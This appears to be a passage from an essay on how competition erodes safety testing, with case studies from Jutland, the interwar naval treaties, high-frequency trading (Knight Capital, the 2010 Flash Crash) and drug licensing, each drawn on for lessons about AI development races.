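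The Admiralty's technical chiefs had reached the same conclusion soon after the battle. Wavell Room quotes Rear-Admiral Frederick Tudor, the Third Sea Lord, who was responsible for the navy's equipment, as saying that "the amount of exposed cordite about the ships was enormous." Beatty was furious. In December 1916 Sir John Jellicoe, who had commanded the whole British fleet at Jutland, took charge of the Admiralty. He suppressed the reports that blamed the handling of ammunition and made the Admiralty withdraw a letter to Beatty that repeated the charge.

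Naval Gazing (2018) reports that both admirals had at least tacitly tolerated the practice, and that the fleet quickly began to enforce its magazine rules and reinstalled doors designed to stop flames. So the navy corrected the fault while its leaders publicly denied that it had caused the losses.

The survival of Beatty's flagship, HMS Lion, is consistent with Lambert's argument but doesn't prove it. Lion's chief gunner, Alexander Grant, had limited the number of charges outside the magazines and kept the doors shut except when men were passing ammunition through. A German shell wrecked one of the ship's turrets, and charges below it later caught fire and sent up a flame as high as the masts, but the ship survived. According to Naval Gazing, Grant had also found Lion's cordite in a terrible state and replaced all of it, so the ship's survival can't show whether the safer handling or the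 fresher cordite mattered. HMS Tiger took nine heavy hits in about nine minutes and survived too, apparently without Grant's rules, so luck also played a part.

Another disaster suggests that the cordite was at fault. In July 1917, when the fleet was enforcing the stricter rules, the battleship HMS Vanguard blew up at anchor with no enemy near. Schleihauf, in *Disaster in Harbour*, considers an accidental cordite explosion the most likely cause. This doesn't refute Lambert, since cordite that decays in storage is a different danger from cordite set on fire by a shell, but it makes it harder to believe that careful crews would have been enough.

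Wavell Room counts Campbell on Lambert's side, but it quotes him saying only that a flash from burning charges reached the magazines, which is compatible with all three explanations. Most likely, each ship was destroyed only because it had all three faults: armour that let the shell in, loose charges that carried the fire, and cordite that exploded instead of burning. A captain could have corrected only the loose charges on the morning of the battle.

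Crews had dropped existing precautions to gain an advantage over the enemy. This was a bigger problem than rushed design, because even the newest of the three ships had been in service for almost three years. Both navies had received the same warning at the Dogger Bank, though neither could see how close the other had come to disaster. The Germans saw what had happened inside Seydlitz and limited the number of charges in their turrets. Lion's captain, Ernle Chatfield, concluded from the same battle that his ship should have fired faster "regardless of ammunition expenditure".

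Caution in battle could also put a ship at a disadvantage. HMS Inflexible had a new system that aimed all its guns from one point, but the crew had tried it only once, a day or two before leaving port, so the gunnery officer went into battle using the older, less accurate method. Its sister ship Invincible used the new system and shot better than any other British battlecruiser that day, fatally damaging the German flagship Lützow before blowing up. The officer in Inflexible made a sensible choice given what he knew, but more practice firings beforehand would have spared him from having to make it.

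### The naval holiday that Germany refused

Politicians had tried to slow the race before the war. In March 1912 Winston Churchill, then First Lord of the Admiralty, offered Germany a "naval holiday". He expected Germany to begin three capital ships (battleships or battlecruisers) in 1913 and Britain to begin five in response. If Germany began none, Britain would begin none either. The Kaiser let him know that such arrangements were possible only between allies. Churchill tried again in October 1913, offering to delay four British ships for a year if Germany delayed two. Germany again declined.

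Under Churchill's proposed one-year pause in building, Britain would have given up more ships than Germany, but its lead would have stayed unchanged, and Germany was building to reduce that lead. German law had also fixed the number of ships in advance, so the navy would have had to reopen a programme that it had worked hard to get through parliament. German shipyards feared losing skilled workers during an idle year, and France and Russia would have gone on building. Many Germans also suspected that Churchill wanted mainly to impress voters who disliked the cost of the navy.

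Each side could easily have checked whether the other had stopped, but one of them didn't want to stop at its current position, and inspections could not have changed that. Similarly, in Stafford and colleagues' race model, a laggard that finds losing unacceptable won't let the leader finish unchallenged.

### Why the Washington Treaty worked for a time

By 1921 Germany's fleet was gone, and the United States, Britain and Japan were in a naval arms race. The United States could have outbuilt everyone, but Congress didn't want to pay for it. Britain was deep in debt, and Japan was spending roughly a third of its national budget on its navy. In November 1921 the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships, finished and unfinished, if Britain and Japan made similar cuts.

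The five powers at the conference signed a treaty in February 1922. No new capital ship could displace more than 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The treaty also capped each fleet's total tonnage.

| | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| **Britain** | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| **Japan** | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| **France** | 175,000 | 60,000 |
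| **Italy** | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The powers also agreed to start no new capital ships for ten years, with a few exceptions. Britain built two, HMS Nelson and HMS Rodney, to match ships that the others already had. Most of the first dreadnoughts were scrapped.

Japan had wanted a fleet 70% as large as the American one and settled for 60%. American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams and knew that it had permission to accept the lower figure, so Hughes could safely hold out for it. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific, which made 60% easier for Japan to defend.

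The treaty removed most of the risk of falling behind by waiting to build. An admiral who put off a new battleship in 1923 knew that his rivals were putting theirs off too. The treaty also slowed obsolescence, since a ten-year-old battleship stays useful longer when nobody may build a better one. Churchill's offer would have done the same for a year, but this time all three leading navies preferred the treaty's ratios to the arms race they expected without them.

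No inspectors enforced the treaty. Each country had to tell the others when it laid down a replacement ship and give its tonnage and main dimensions. The others could check much of this themselves. A battleship spent months or years on one of a few large slipways, often in view of a busy harbour, where naval officers posted to embassies could count hulls. It also needed armour and guns from a few known factories and money that a parliament usually had to vote in public. A country that cheated would have gained little for several years, because a battleship is no use until finished, and by then the others could have started their own. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, the news that a rival had resumed would have arrived well before the rival gained much from it. Governments that want to agree limits on AI have no similarly visible construction to monitor.

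Counting ships was much easier than weighing them. Several Italian and Japanese cruisers exceeded the weight limit for their type by more than a thousand tons, and nobody could prove it by looking at them in port.

### Where the rivalry went

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the size of individual cruisers at 10,000 tons and their guns at 8 inches, but it didn't cap their number. All five signatories were soon building cruisers at or near the maximum size, though few had needed ships that large before. A conference in Geneva in 1927 tried to limit cruiser numbers but failed, mainly because Britain wanted many small cruisers to protect its trade and the United States wanted fewer, larger ones. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines for Britain, the United States and Japan. It also extended the pause in building capital ships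 to the end of 1936. France and Italy could not agree on equal fleets and did not accept the main limits.

The 1922 treaty also limited aircraft carriers, but the limit was generous for a type of ship that hardly existed. Countries could even convert some capital ships into carriers instead of scrapping them. The United States built Lexington and Saratoga this way, and Japan built Akagi and Kaga. By stopping the battleship race, the treaty pushed money and designers towards carriers, which later made battleships obsolete.

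The pause also gave navies time to experiment. In a US exercise in January 1929, the carrier Saratoga left the main fleet and launched a mock air attack on the Panama Canal at dawn. Nobody had signed the treaty for this purpose, and navies would probably have tried out carriers without it. But the US Navy spent more than a decade learning from exercises what carriers could do before it had to depend on them in a war.

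### Why it ended in 1936

The ratios had suited Japan's government in 1922, but many of its naval officers never accepted them. They grew angrier after 1930, when the government agreed to limits on cruisers against the naval staff's advice. After Japan's army seized Manchuria in 1931, politicians who favoured agreement with Britain and the United States lost influence, and some were killed. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the treaty. In January 1936 it walked out of a new conference in London when the other powers refused to let it have a fleet as large as theirs.

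Britain, France and the United States signed another treaty in March 1936, but it limited the size of ships and guns and no longer the number of ships. The older treaties lapsed on 31 December that year, and British yards laid down two battleships the next day.

The two years' notice had given every country time to prepare, so none gained much by leaving first. But nothing in the treaty could stop a member from leaving, and it had lasted only as long as all three leading navies preferred it to an arms race. Once Japan was out, the others also no longer knew what it was building. In 1937 it began building the battleship Yamato behind screens. The ship displaced more than 60,000 tons and carried 18.1-inch guns. The US Navy did not learn the true size of the guns until after the war, when American carrier aircraft had already sunk the ship.

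## What did the race for speed do to testing in financial trading?

High-frequency trading firms, which use computers to buy and sell within fractions of a second, may have a few millionths of a second to respond to a rival, where a navy had months or years to respond to a rival's new ship. The firms compete on latency, the delay between an event in the market and the moment a firm's response reaches an exchange, because being first is profitable even when everyone has the same news.

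Suppose a company's shares trade on exchanges A and B. On B, a market maker (a firm that offers to buy and sell all day and earns the gap between its two prices) is offering 200 shares at £10.01. A large buyer on A then pushes the price up to £10.02, which leaves the offer on B stale. Whoever reaches B first can buy the 200 shares at £10.01, sell them on A at £10.02 and keep £2 before fees. Traders call this sniping. The market maker loses £2 unless it cancels its offer in time, so it has to compete on speed too.

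Say ten equally fast firms take part, including the market maker. The exchange's computer handles messages one at a time, so even if all ten arrive together, one of them goes first. The market maker cancels its offer in time in one race out of ten, and loses £1.80 per race on average. It recovers the money by quoting slightly worse prices to everybody, including investors who aren't in the race. If one firm buys a faster connection, it wins every time until the other nine buy one too. Each firm's chance of winning then returns to one in ten, but all ten have to pay for the faster connection.

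Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the race on exchanges accepting orders at any instant and processing them in order of arrival. Trading floors had similar rules, but no clerk could tell which of two shouts came first if they were a thousandth of a second apart. A computer can, so firms always have a reason to be slightly faster. Budish and colleagues found that competition had raised the speed a firm needed to catch profitable opportunities but had not made those opportunities smaller or rarer. Firms have paid for microwave links between cities, cables under oceans and space on the roofs of exchanges, and in 2021 there were reports of dedicated satellite links between continents.

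### How often firms race, and what it costs

For years nobody could count the races between traders, because the usual market data leave out failed attempts to trade. NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* compares this to seeing the winner of a race and none of the losers. For *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) had help from Britain's financial regulator, which used its legal powers to obtain every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange over nine weeks in 2015. The data contained about 2.2 billion messages, including the exchange's notices to traders that they were too late. The researchers counted a race whenever at least two traders tried to trade at the same price at almost the same moment and some succeeded while others failed.

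Each of the 100 largest British shares had 537 races a day on average, or about one a minute. Most often, the winner beat the next trader by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). In about 4% of races, the loser's message reached the exchange slightly earlier, but the exchange processed the winner's first because of random delays in its computers. Races accounted for 22% of the trading volume in those shares, and six firms won 82% of the races.

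An average race was worth about £2, and in about a fifth of races the winner had lost money a second later. These small sums add up to roughly half a basis point, or 50p on every £10,000 that investors trade outside the races. The average cost of trading immediately was a little over £3 per £10,000, and Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending the races would cut it by 17%. They estimate that races in stock markets worldwide are worth about $5 billion a year, with a range from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. This estimate extrapolates from one exchange in one autumn and leaves out futures, bonds and currencies. They also point out that electronic trading as a whole has made trading cheaper, and that a household saving for retirement needn't worry about half a basis point.

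For testing, the winning margin in these races matters more than the money at stake. A program that spends 10 microseconds checking whether an order makes sense will lose most of the races it could have won, because the check takes much longer than a firm can safely trail its rivals. Budish, Cramton and Shim told the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, that the present market design gives firms a reason to give up robust code for speed. Their argument is about incentives, and Aquilina and colleagues measured the races, not which checks firms ran or skipped.

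A firm also has to test new software before using it, which takes much longer than a race. If six firms took 82% of the $5 billion a year worldwide, as they took 82% of London's races, each would earn an average of about $13 million a week. A firm that lost every race while it tested an upgrade for another week would lose that amount. If the extra week would reveal a fault that could cost $460 million, as a real one did, the test would be worth running whenever the chance of such a fault was above about 3%.

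### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

On 3 July 2012, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, approved a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The exchange planned to open it 29 days later, on 1 August. Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker that handled about a tenth of all US share trading, had to change its software so its customers could take part.

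The changes affected a router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Knight's programmers meant to delete Power Peg and reuse its flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order, to switch on the new code.

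Power Peg had once counted the shares it bought and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. After the change, Power Peg would keep buying or selling without stopping if anyone switched it on.

Technicians began copying the new code to the router's eight servers on Friday 27 July, three working days before the programme opened. One of them missed a server, and nobody checked the work. Knight had no written rule requiring a check.

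When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag switched on Power Peg. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the router sent out millions of smaller ones and made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight's staff looked for the cause while the system was still trading, and removed the new code from the seven good servers, which then began running Power Peg too. After about 45 minutes, Knight owned $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't have. Getting out of these positions cost more than $460 million.

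Knight's error also affected other investors, giving some worse prices than they should have got and others better ones. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading during those minutes and the price moved by more than 10%. But Knight suffered most of the damage. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the firm came to the edge of bankruptcy. Knight merged with another trading firm the summer after the error.

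### What competition explains about Knight

The exchange set the opening date, and Knight had a commercial reason to meet it because its customers were brokers who could have sent their orders to a competitor. The people working towards that date may have been hurrying when they missed a server. But the SEC didn't find that Knight had skipped any test to be ready in time, and most of the faults predated the programme.

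Knight had left unused code on its live servers for nine years. No deadline stopped it from retesting Power Peg in 2005. Some other teams at Knight had written procedures for installing code, and one trading group had programs that shut down automatically when their losses or gains passed a limit, so the firm knew how to do both. In October 2011 it had lost nearly $7.5 million when a desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise. It fixed that system but didn't check whether others could fail in similar ways.

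Knight also received 97 warnings on the morning itself. Starting at about 8.01 a.m., before the market opened at 9.30, an internal system sent staff emails that mentioned the router and included the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and its staff generally didn't read them.

The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the disaster. A second technician could have checked the eighth server without delaying Knight's entry into the programme on its first day, so competition did not force Knight to skip the check. Competition probably did make the mistake more expensive, because a slower router, or one that paused to compare outgoing orders with incoming ones, would have lost less money before somebody noticed.

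Knight installed the code in stages, but the programme had no live orders until 1 August, so the stages could hardly show how the servers would treat them. The exchange was better placed to run a pilot. It could have opened the programme for a few stocks first, and every broker would have learned something before much money was at risk.

### The Flash Crash, 6 May 2010

Knight's fault was in its own computers, and the firm could have found it. Two years earlier, American markets had fallen and recovered within about half an hour, although most of the programs involved were working as designed.

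This account follows the edited summary of the SEC and CFTC's joint report in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). Markets were already nervous about Greek government debt. At 2.32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the company was selling them to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Its program aimed to account for 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

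High-frequency traders bought some of the first contracts and soon wanted to sell them. With few other buyers, they sold them to each other. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half the total volume, but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The selling program reacted to volume, so this trading made it sell faster. If outside buyers take 10,000 contracts a minute, a program set to sell 9% of volume sells 900. If traders passing the same contracts back and forth raise the volume to 50,000, it sells 4,500, even though there are no new buyers.

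The E-mini's price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. At 2.45 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose.

Individual shares kept falling. Many market makers had programmed their systems to pause after a sudden price move so that people could check whether the data were right. Each firm could have tested this sensible precaution on its own systems and found that it worked, but on 6 May many of them paused at about the same time. Some came back with worse prices, and a significant number left the market completely. Orders to sell at any price then met "stub quotes", which market makers post only because they are required to quote a price. Some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at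 least 60% above or below those of a few minutes before.

No firm could have discovered this alone, because it couldn't get the other firms' code. The firms would have had to test together, or the exchange would have had to simulate all of them.

Parts of the explanation are still disputed. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton (2010) wrote that there was "no one culprit". *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined every E-mini account and found that high-frequency traders followed the same trading pattern as on the three days before. Together with other short-term traders, they never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. The market data company Nanex argued that the mutual fund company's program had not placed the kind of orders that push prices down, but other researchers cited in *The Flash Crash* found that half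 of the program's sell orders were of that kind. According to Encyclopedia.pub, American prosecutors charged the trader Navinder Singh Sarao in 2015 with 22 criminal counts, which included using a program to place thousands of deceptive orders shortly before the crash.

The seller chose the wrong program, a mistake it could have avoided on its own, since no rival was pressing it to finish. Within the previous year, it had made a sale at least as large using a mixture of manual orders and programs that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell then, but only 20 minutes on 6 May.

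### Four kinds of brake

Regulators and exchanges have tried several ways to make fast trading safer. Knight and the Flash Crash needed different ones.

| Brake | How it works | A fault like Knight's | A crash like 6 May 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Checks on each order** | Block orders outside set limits | Can stop it, if the check comes after the last program | Can block a sale at a penny, but not the general fall |
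| **Required testing and kill switches** | Find faults before use, and withdraw orders afterwards | Can prevent or shorten it | Little help, since firms test separately |
| **Trading halts** | Stop everyone from trading a product | Leave the faulty program running | Can interrupt it |
| **Speed bumps and batch auctions** | Reduce the reward for being first | No direct effect | May help, if market makers offer more at each price |

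### Checks before each order

Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to have automatic controls that stop mistaken orders and orders above a preset dollar amount. Each broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. Because the rule covers every broker with direct access to an American exchange, none should lose races to a competitor that skips the checks.

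Knight had been bound by the rule for more than a year when it lost $460 million. It checked orders at several points before they reached the router, but not enough as they left it. On 1 August the unwanted shares built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. Staff had to watch a screen that didn't display the limits and that lagged when trading was heavy.

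Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls before the rule took effect and concluded that the firm complied. The reviewers mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. They didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive's certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, a drafting error that nobody noticed. Staff were still adding important systems to the written description of the controls in July 2012.

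So a firm could conclude that it was obeying the rule and still be unprotected. The SEC (2013) enforced the rule for the first time when it announced that Knight would pay $12 million. The penalty was less than 3% of what the error had already cost Knight, and other brokers probably learned more from the loss than from the penalty.

European supervisors still find weak checks on trading orders. After a flash crash in Nordic markets in 2022, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and national regulators reviewed how investment firms screen their orders. Most firms had built checks into their trading, but ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) calls their practices "often divergent and not always robust". It distinguishes hard blocks, which stop an order, from soft blocks, which warn the trader. ESMA doesn't count a block as hard if a trader can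 override it alone, and says traders shouldn't be able to avoid one by splitting a large order. EU rules require hard blocks and leave soft ones optional because a trader in a hurry has an incentive to click past a warning.

### Required testing and kill switches

The EU's main law on financial markets, MiFID II, and the detailed rules known as RTS 6 also require an investment firm to test each trading strategy before using it and after every material change. The firm must check once a year whether it complies with each article. Exchanges must make their members certify that they have tested their algorithms, as the blog post *surveilling for disorderly trading* (2018) describes.

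The draft text *RTS 6* (2015) also requires firms to have a kill switch that can withdraw all or some of their orders, and to know at all times which program or trader is responsible for each order. Knight would have failed both requirements. Its account mixed positions from several sources, so its staff couldn't quickly see where the shares were coming from. They also had no instructions about when to disconnect, so even with a kill switch, they might not have been sure they were allowed to use it.

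An obligation to test before use makes testing less of a competitive disadvantage, since rivals in the EU have to spend the time too. It is harder to say how many failures the obligation has prevented, because faults found in testing never reach the market and firms rarely disclose them. Supervisors can see that firms interpret the rules differently. ESMA reports that some firms may treat trading in many products and markets as one strategy, while others may claim to have thousands. A firm that treats all its trading as one strategy can truthfully say that it tested the strategy even if it tested very little of what it does.

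The stress test also has a gap. It requires systems to cope with twice the highest volume of the previous six months, but on 6 May 2010, traders who had switched to manual trading faced a nearly tenfold increase. Although the two figures have different baselines, a firm could probably pass the test and still not cope with such a day.

ESMA published its briefing in February 2026 partly because firms now use AI in their trading programs. Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 mentions AI, and the EU's AI Act does not currently class algorithmic trading as high-risk, so ESMA applies the existing rules. It says firms should consider testing again after retraining a machine-learning component, and it warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large, untested change. Firms must also be able to explain how AI affects their programs' decisions.

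A firm that buys its trading program remains fully responsible for it. In its briefing, ESMA expects the contract to give the firm access to test records and the power to suspend the program without the supplier's consent. A firm under pressure to adopt a program therefore can't use the excuse that the developer must have tested it. The briefing is guidance, however, and is not binding.

### Trading halts

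The five-second stop on 6 May is the best evidence for trading halts. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that the Chicago exchange's safeguard takes effect when a chain of automatic orders would move the E-mini's price by more than 6 index points. During the pause, traders can add, change or cancel orders, but no trades take place. The exchange then holds an auction to find a new starting price. Buyers came back during those five seconds, and the fall ended. It might have ended without the pause, and there is no way to test that, but the timing suggests that the pause helped.

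Prices did not fall far enough that day to trigger the market-wide trading halts, so regulators added halts for single stocks. From June 2010, if the price of an S&P 500 stock moved 10% within five minutes, every American exchange stopped trading it for five minutes. In September, regulators extended the rule to about a thousand companies and some exchange-traded funds, which trade like shares.

When firms pause trading individually, the remaining orders have hardly anyone to trade with and can execute at a penny. A halt by the exchange prevents this by stopping all trading, and it lets firms check their data without losing business to rivals.

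Single-stock halts can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, the prices of many exchange-traded funds diverged from the value of the shares they held, and the rules made after 2010 didn't adequately protect investors, according to Encyclopedia.pub. A market maker can't easily price a fund when some of the shares it holds have stopped trading. Halts give people time to find out what is wrong with a program, but they begin only after prices have moved a long way and somebody has already lost money.

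### Taking away the reward for speed

All of these brakes leave firms with a reason to be faster, which some exchanges have tried to weaken. IEX, an American stock exchange, delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds. Its own computers receive price changes from other exchanges without that delay and can adjust certain orders before a sniper's order arrives. In the example at the start, IEX would move the offer from £10.01 to £10.02 while the ten firms' messages were still on their way. The protection covers only orders that IEX reprices itself. To cancel an ordinary offer, a market maker has to send a message through the same delay as everyone else.

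Budish and colleagues proposed a more thorough change. In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then carries out all the trades together at a single price. If the news from exchange A arrives 40 milliseconds into the interval, the market maker has 60 milliseconds left to cancel its offer, which is plenty. If it fails to cancel, the nine firms that want its 200 shares gain nothing by arriving first, so they have to outbid each other. The price rises to almost £10.02, and the market maker loses almost nothing.

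Speed still matters if news arrives in the last instant before an auction. A firm with a lead of 10 microseconds would benefit in about one interval in 10,000. It could spend a thousand microseconds checking each order and miss the cut-off only about 1% of the time. Of the four brakes, auctions are the only one that lets firms check orders carefully with almost no disadvantage, and nobody has to inspect the firms' code. Budish and colleagues also expect market makers to offer more shares at each price, which should make small flash crashes less likely. Auctions wouldn't have saved Knight, because its router would still have sent in its millions of orders.

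The evidence for batch auctions comes mainly from theory, simulations and calculations like the 17% saving, which assumes that traders would otherwise behave as they do now. Exchanges already use auctions when a wrong price would do the most harm. The Chicago exchange, for example, uses them to open each trading day and to restart trading after a halt. Exchanges have mostly kept the continuous system for ordinary trading.

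Exchanges have a financial reason to keep the current system. a16z crypto's *High-frequency trading and the design of financial markets* summarises a talk in which Budish argued that modern stock exchanges make their money from data and speed, not trading fees. They sell fast price feeds and space for traders' computers next to their own. A firm that no longer gains from being 10 microseconds faster won't pay much for either. If one exchange switched to batch auctions on its own, it might attract investors with lower costs, but if it succeeded, others would probably copy it, and all of them would lose the income from selling data and speed. The few firms that win most of the races also want to keep things as they are.

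Regulators could impose the change on every exchange at once, but they have mostly ruled on proposals one at a time. IEX proposed its delay in 2015, and the Chicago Stock Exchange proposed one in 2016. Three more exchanges, including the London Metal Exchange, followed in 2019. In 2021 Aquilina and colleagues still found no broad agreement among regulators on what, if anything, to do about the race.

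## Do licensing rules for drugs and aircraft hold when a rival is ahead?

A licence can remove the disadvantage of falling behind while testing, because it makes every competitor test. If the two insurers in the earlier example had to run the half-year test to get a licence to use their AI model, neither would lose customers to the other by testing. Each would get 24 instead of 12 without having to trust the other. Medicines and airliners have needed licences for decades, and their makers have come under heavy pressure to hurry.

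### Two disasters and two laws

In 1937 the Massengill company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug for infections. Its chief chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous relative of antifreeze. The company's laboratory approved the mixture's appearance, taste and fragrance, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, and no law required it to test for toxicity. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* reports 105 deaths. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the remaining bottles only because Massengill had mislabeled the product an elixir, a name reserved for medicines containing alcohol.

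A bill to strengthen the drug laws had been stuck in Congress for five years until the deaths led Congress to pass it. From 1938 a company had to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. But it could start selling 60 days after filing its application if the FDA did not object, as American Nurse's *FDA marks 50 years of Kefauver-Harris amendment* explains, so a drug could go on sale simply because an examiner had run out of time.

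One of the first applications Frances Kelsey reviewed as an FDA medical officer was for the sedative thalidomide, which Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved, according to Clarke's *50 Years Ago*. Kelsey didn't trust the safety data from the Merrell company and kept asking for more. Merrell withdrew the application after it became clear in late 1961 that the drug caused severe birth defects. Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* puts the toll at more than 10,000 children in 46 countries, and an estimated 17 in the United States.

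Some of those 17 mothers got the drug abroad, and others got it from American doctors. Merrell could not sell thalidomide without FDA approval, but it could give out samples for research. The licensing rule kept the drug off the market, but about 20,000 American patients still took it under the research exemption, in what *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* calls an unregulated clinical trial.

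In 1962 Congress tightened the law again. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and they had to wait for the FDA to approve it, however long that took. The FDA also gained more control over trials on patients.

### Why a company cannot gain by skipping a trial

A company normally tests a new drug on people in three phases. In phase 1 it gives the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to look for side effects and find a safe dose. In phase 2 it tries the drug on up to a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. In phase 3 it compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment, in hundreds or thousands of patients. Each phase exposes more people than the last, so a dangerous drug usually fails before many have taken it.

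A company that skipped phase 2 would beat a careful rival to market only if its phase 3 trial succeeded. It would run the most expensive trial with a dose it had hardly tested, on a drug that might not work. Only about one in ten drugs that enter phase 1 wins approval, so the chance of a fault is far higher than the insurers' 20%.

Drug companies still race each other when they need a licence. A company that starts its trials a year ahead keeps that lead, and can extend it by recruiting patients faster or by persuading the FDA to accept an easier test.

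### Accelerated approval

In the 1980s the pressure for an easier drug approval test came mainly from patients. Someone expected to die of AIDS within two years could not wait for a long trial, and had little to lose from a drug that might not work. In October 1988 more than a thousand protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to drugs, but few wanted to abolish testing. In 1994 some AIDS activists asked the FDA not to approve a new drug, saquinavir, until its maker had tested it in a much larger trial.

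Since 1992 the FDA has granted "accelerated approval" to some drugs for serious diseases before the company has shown that patients live longer or feel better. The company can instead use a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that researchers believe predicts such a benefit, like whether a tumour shrinks. It must then run a confirmatory trial to show that the benefit is real.

Approving a drug before its trial is finished reverses the company's incentives. Before approval, each extra month of testing costs the company a month of sales. After approval, it can sell the drug while the trial is unfinished, and a bad result could end those sales. Patients also have less reason to join a trial that may give them a placebo when a doctor can prescribe the drug.

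The inspector general of the US health department counted 278 accelerated approvals up to the end of 2021, of which 104 still had incomplete confirmatory trials (HHS OIG, *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*). About a third of those, 35, had trials past their planned completion date. That share understates how often companies miss deadlines, because many of the 104 were recent approvals whose trials were not yet due. Another study, summarised by HCPLive, looked at 100 trials that were finished or due by September 2021 and found that 54 were late. Companies had completed half of the 54 by then, typically a year after the deadline.

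Some delays lasted much longer. The confirmatory trial of Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, finished in 2019, 64 months late, BioPharma Dive reported. The drug did not improve newborns' health, yet the FDA didn't withdraw its approval until April 2023. Exondys, approved in 2016 to treat a muscle-wasting disease, was still on sale eight years later with no trial confirming that it works, according to BioSpace's *Inspector General Questions FDA’s Accelerated Approval for Biogen, Sarepta Drugs*. From 2018 to 2021, the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on drugs with overdue trials.

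Many of the drugs turn out to work, so late trials don't prove that the FDA was wrong to approve them. BioCentury's *HHS OIG highlights flaws in three accelerated approvals* (2025) reported that the inspector general later examined three contested approvals and found procedural anomalies but no malfeasance or systemic problems.

Congress has since strengthened the FDA's position with a law, passed in December 2022, that lets the agency require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, according to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. Companies must also report on their progress about every six months, and the FDA has a quicker procedure for withdrawing a drug. The power to require an earlier trial matters most, because the FDA can use it while the company still needs approval.

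The FDA still grants accelerated approval. On 3 December 2026, *FDA Grants Accelerated Approval to Tirabrutinib for R/R PCNSL* (Eleazar, 2026) reported its use for a pill against a brain lymphoma that has returned or resisted treatment. Regular approvals can also rely on surrogate endpoints. Most approvals of adult cancer drugs over the past two decades were regular approvals for additional uses, based on such endpoints, according to a study summarised in RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*. Regular approval doesn't automatically oblige a company to run a confirmatory trial.

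All drug companies face the same licensing rules, so none loses ground by obeying them. But a company that does more testing than the rules require can lose ground. Once the FDA accepts a surrogate endpoint for a disease, a company that chose to run the longer trial measuring the clinical outcome itself before applying for approval would fall years behind.

### Does waiting for approval cost lives?

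Patients can die while a good drug waits for its licence, and they are harder to identify than the victims of a bad one. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had more than halved the number of new drugs, and that patients had lost more from this than they gained from avoiding useless products. Part of the decline was probably no loss, because when the government had older drugs retested, reviewers judged nearly a third of them ineffective.

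Better evidence comes from a change that sped up the FDA's drug reviews. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that let the agency hire more reviewers, and in return the agency works to deadlines. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved up to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn as unsafe had led to the loss of at most 56,000.

That is a strong case against leaving applications in a queue but a much weaker one against requiring trials, because the fees paid for staff to review the evidence sooner and did not reduce the evidence a company had to produce. The deadlines may also have done some harm. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, although FDA staff disputed their data. If they are right, hiring more examiners is a better way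 to speed up reviews than imposing deadlines.

### How Airbus's orders changed Boeing's plans

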